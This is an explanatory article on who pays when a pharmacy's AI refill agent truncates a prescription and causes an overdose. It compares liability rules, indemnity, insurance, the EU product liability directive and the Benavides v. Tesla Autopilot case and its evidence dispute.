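If every company can pay, the patient collects $200,000. If the vendor is insolvent and pays nothing, the result depends on the state. Under *joint liability*, the patient can collect the whole loss from any company at fault. In Florida, each defendant in a negligence case instead pays only its own percentage, under Public.Law's *Fla. Stat. 768.81*. Some states mix the two rules, as Florida once did. After 1987, it kept joint liability for financial losses if a defendant was at least as much at fault as the claimant, according to RumbergerKirk's *Potential Exposure Under Florida’s Evolving Joint and Several Liability Landscape*. California still applies joint liability to financial losses but not to pain.

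| Rule, if the vendor pays nothing | Pharmacy pays | Clinic pays | Patient collects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each company pays its own share | $100,000 | $40,000 | $140,000 |
| Joint liability for bills and wages only | $132,143 | $52,857 | $185,000 |
| Joint liability for everything | $142,857 | $57,143 | $200,000 |

In the last two rows, the pharmacy and the clinic are assumed to split the vendor's unpaid share in proportion to their own fault, five to two. Joint liability is hard on the clinic, which pays $57,143 for a fifth of the fault. But somebody has to bear the vendor's share, and the pharmacy chose the vendor, while the patient had no say. Joint liability also gives the pharmacy a reason to pick a vendor that is solvent and insured.

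### Contracts and insurance

An *indemnity* is a promise to reimburse someone for a loss. It moves money between the companies after the patient's claim and can undo the jury's division. Suppose the vendor is solvent and its contract requires the pharmacy to indemnify it. The vendor pays the patient $60,000 and then bills the pharmacy, so the pharmacy ends up paying $160,000 in total and the vendor pays nothing. The patient still collects $200,000.

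The vendor can also make such a promise to the pharmacy. If the vendor had agreed to reimburse the pharmacy for losses caused by its software, up to $25,000, the pharmacy's cost would fall from $100,000 to $75,000. According to Observer's piece, vendors almost certainly cap such promises. An insolvent vendor's indemnity would be worth little or nothing.

The pharmacy then turns to its insurer. A policy for dispensing errors should cover its own $100,000 unless it excludes harm from AI. The $60,000 it owes the vendor is less certain to be covered, because liability policies often exclude debts a company took on only by contract. In Europe, the law firm Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that treating software as a product may blur the line between product and cyber insurance. A product insurer and a cyber insurer could then each say that the other should pay.

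### The same facts under four sets of rules

| Rules | Who must prove what | Where the claim may fail | What the patient might collect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary frameworks alone | Nobody has to prove anything, because the patient has no legal claim | The companies decline to pay | Whatever they offer |
| US negligence, no usable logs | Patient proves carelessness, causation and loss from the box, the prescription and medical records | The pharmacy says that the clinic ordered 10 mg, and nobody can show otherwise | Anything from nothing to $200,000 |
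| US negligence, good logs | Patient proves the same things, with records of the handoff and the settings | Medical causation; a company that can't pay | $200,000, or $140,000 under Florida's rule if the vendor is insolvent |
| EU directive, vendor withholds its logs | Patient proves the injury and a plausible case; vendor must then disprove a defect | The agent is too old for the new rules; the vendor is insolvent | $200,000 from the vendor |

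No country relies on voluntary frameworks alone, but considering a claim under them alone shows how much they leave to other law. The developer's framework does not promise to compensate anyone, and the patient can't enforce any testing promise the vendor has published. The companies might still pay to protect their reputations, perhaps quickly, since there would be no trial.

Missing logs do not necessarily defeat an American claim. Wrong tablets in the pharmacy's own box are fairly good evidence that the pharmacy was careless. If the pharmacy wants to blame the vendor or the clinic, it generally has to prove their fault, and without logs it may fail and owe the full $200,000. Good logs could therefore cost the patient money in a state like Florida, because they would let the pharmacy shift 30% of the loss to an insolvent vendor. But without good logs, the patient could also lose the whole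 claim. If the pharmacy produced an electronic order for 10 mg and the clinic denied having sent it, a jury might not know which company to believe, and the patient, who has the burden of proof, could recover nothing.

The consequences of missing logs also depend on why they are missing. If the pharmacy deleted them on schedule before anyone complained, it may face no penalty. If it deleted them after the lawyer's letter, a federal judge can order measures to repair the damage to the patient's case. The judge can also tell jurors to presume that the logs were unfavourable to the pharmacy, but only if the pharmacy meant to keep them from the patient. Some state courts are less strict about intent.

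The EU directive is much tougher on a vendor that withholds its logs. Once the vendor disobeys the disclosure order, the court presumes both the defect and its link to the overdose. To rebut these presumptions, the vendor would have to show, for example, that the message arrived without the word "half", which is hard without the log it is refusing to produce. If it failed, it would owe the patient the full $200,000 even though the pharmacy was also at fault, but it could then try to recover part of that from the pharmacy.

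The directive helps much less if the vendor is insolvent. The vendor's refusal would probably not count against the developer, so the patient would probably have only a negligence claim against the pharmacy or clinic. The new rules may also not apply, either because the agent is too old or because the patient's country is late in passing its own law. On 4 December, Matheson reported that Ireland had not published a draft of its law, although the government said it would meet the deadline.

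### Benavides v. Tesla

An American lawsuit over a car crash has tested several of these steps. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, can steer and control speed, but the driver has to stay attentive. When McGee bent down to look for a dropped phone, the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

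After a crash, the car's computer normally packs its data into a "snapshot" and sends it to Tesla, which can use it to make a video of what the car's systems detected. Benavides Leon's family and Angulo began asking for the crash data and video in May 2023. Tesla said it had searched its servers by the car's identifiers, found some video and log data but no snapshot, and concluded that the car had never sent one.

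The Florida Highway Patrol had the car's computers. The plaintiffs obtained them in August 2024, and their experts recovered the whole snapshot. They also found that the car had sent it to Tesla after the crash, so Tesla had had it all along, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025).

The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding the data and trying to destroy it. They asked Judge Beth Bloom to rule against Tesla outright, or at least to treat Autopilot as defective. She refused both requests in April 2025. Courts usually reserve such penalties for cases where a party acted wilfully or in bad faith, its conduct harmed the other side's case, and a milder penalty would not be enough. Bloom found negligence rather than deliberate concealment, and noted that the plaintiffs had the data three months before trial.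 She ordered Tesla to pay the fees and costs that its failure had caused. The EU directive's presumption, by contrast, does not depend on bad faith.

The jury still heard about Tesla's handling of the data. Tesla's lawyer called it "clumsy" and told jurors that the recovered data helped Tesla's case, according to PC Gamer's *Tesla claimed to have lost key evidence in wrongful death suit*. In a post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) argued that the plaintiffs had used the issue to inflame the jury with a false story of a cover-up. The motion quotes the plaintiffs' expert, who told the press she thought the jury had awarded punitive damages because of the data.

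The jury could not decide the case from the records alone, because each side could use them. The plaintiffs argued that the log data would prove the car's radar had detected the SUV from more than 350 feet away. Tesla stressed that McGee's foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features. The jury still had to decide which precautions Tesla owed. The plaintiffs named three: restricting Autopilot to suitable roads, watching the driver with a camera, and braking for objects outside the lane. Tesla replied that no car in 2019 had all three.

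In August 2025, the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett. The jury set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla owes $42.57 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs, according to Parameter. Under Florida's rule, they can't collect McGee's share, about $86 million, from Tesla.

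Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, Insurance Journal (2026) reports, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. The parties disagree about how to apply a Florida law that limits punitive damages to three times the compensation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026) argues that the limit should be based on Tesla's share of the compensation, which would cut the $200 million in punitive damages to $127.71 million. Bloom based it on the full $129 million, so the award stood. Florida, Alabama and Georgia have backed Tesla, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. On 9 November 2026, more than seven years after the crash, Tesla was still asking the court to throw out the verdict, Curley (2026) reports in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M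 Fatal Crash Verdict*.

In a separate case, a Florida state judge sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" violations, a ruling Electrek mistakenly attributes to the trial judge. CleanTechnica (2025) reports that Tesla produced 123,000 pages in that separate case in July 2025, nearly two years after the first of two orders to disclose evidence.

### What does not carry over to software agents

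The plaintiffs recovered the snapshot because the police had kept part of the car. A refill agent leaves nothing similar for the police to keep, because its logs are on servers that the pharmacy, the vendor or their cloud host controls. If the only copy of the snapshot had been on Tesla's servers, the plaintiffs might have had to accept Tesla's statement that none existed.

Tesla also built the car, wrote its software and received its data, so its records covered most of the car's behaviour. The patient needs records from at least three companies, and the clinic's log will be hard to interpret without the vendor's.

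The driver also made fault easier to divide. McGee admitted that the crash would not have happened if he had been paying attention. Nobody was watching the refill agent when it placed its order, so there is no human supervisor to take two-thirds of the blame, as McGee did. The companies would have to divide nearly all of it among themselves, and each would blame software that another controls.

The biggest difference may be money. A claim worth $129 million can pay for years of argument and experts who recover data from damaged computers. If the patient's lawyer took a third of the $200,000 and the experts cost $80,000, the patient would keep about $53,000. Many lawyers would turn the case down or settle early for much less. Readable logs would reduce the experts' work, which might help people with ordinary injuries more than any change in the legal test.

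### What the pharmacy should have done beforehand

To defend itself against a negligence claim, the pharmacy would need to show that it had taken reasonable care before the accident. The most important precaution was to leave the pharmacist's approval step switched on. The software should have required a named person's consent and a reason before a manager could switch it off, and someone should have checked how many changes of strength then went through without a pharmacist's review.

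Observer's piece recommends testing an agent on the company's own work before launch and supervising it afterwards. For the pharmacy, this means testing awkward cases, such as out-of-stock tablets and half doses, and repeating the tests whenever the vendor changes the model. Testing one long message might have revealed that the software was cutting instructions short.

The pharmacy also needed to record messages exactly as they arrived, store its hashes with an outside party, and keep the records for at least as long as a patient could sue. It should also have practised finding them, since Tesla's trouble began when a search missed data on its own servers. A pharmacy could pick a random refill every few months and try to collect every record of it, including the vendor's. Its contract should give it a right to the vendor's logs, and it should know whom to call to stop automatic deletion.

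Suppose the pharmacy had done all this. The pharmacist saw the change to 10 mg and phoned the clinic, where an employee wrongly confirmed one tablet a day. The pharmacy's recording of the call and its log would give it a strong defence. A jury might put 60% of the fault on the clinic and 40% on the vendor, whose software still lost the word "half". If the vendor was insolvent, the patient would collect $120,000 from the clinic under Florida's rule, and the pharmacy would owe nothing. The patient would recover the other $80,000 only if the vendor had insurance, which the pharmacy could have required in the contract.
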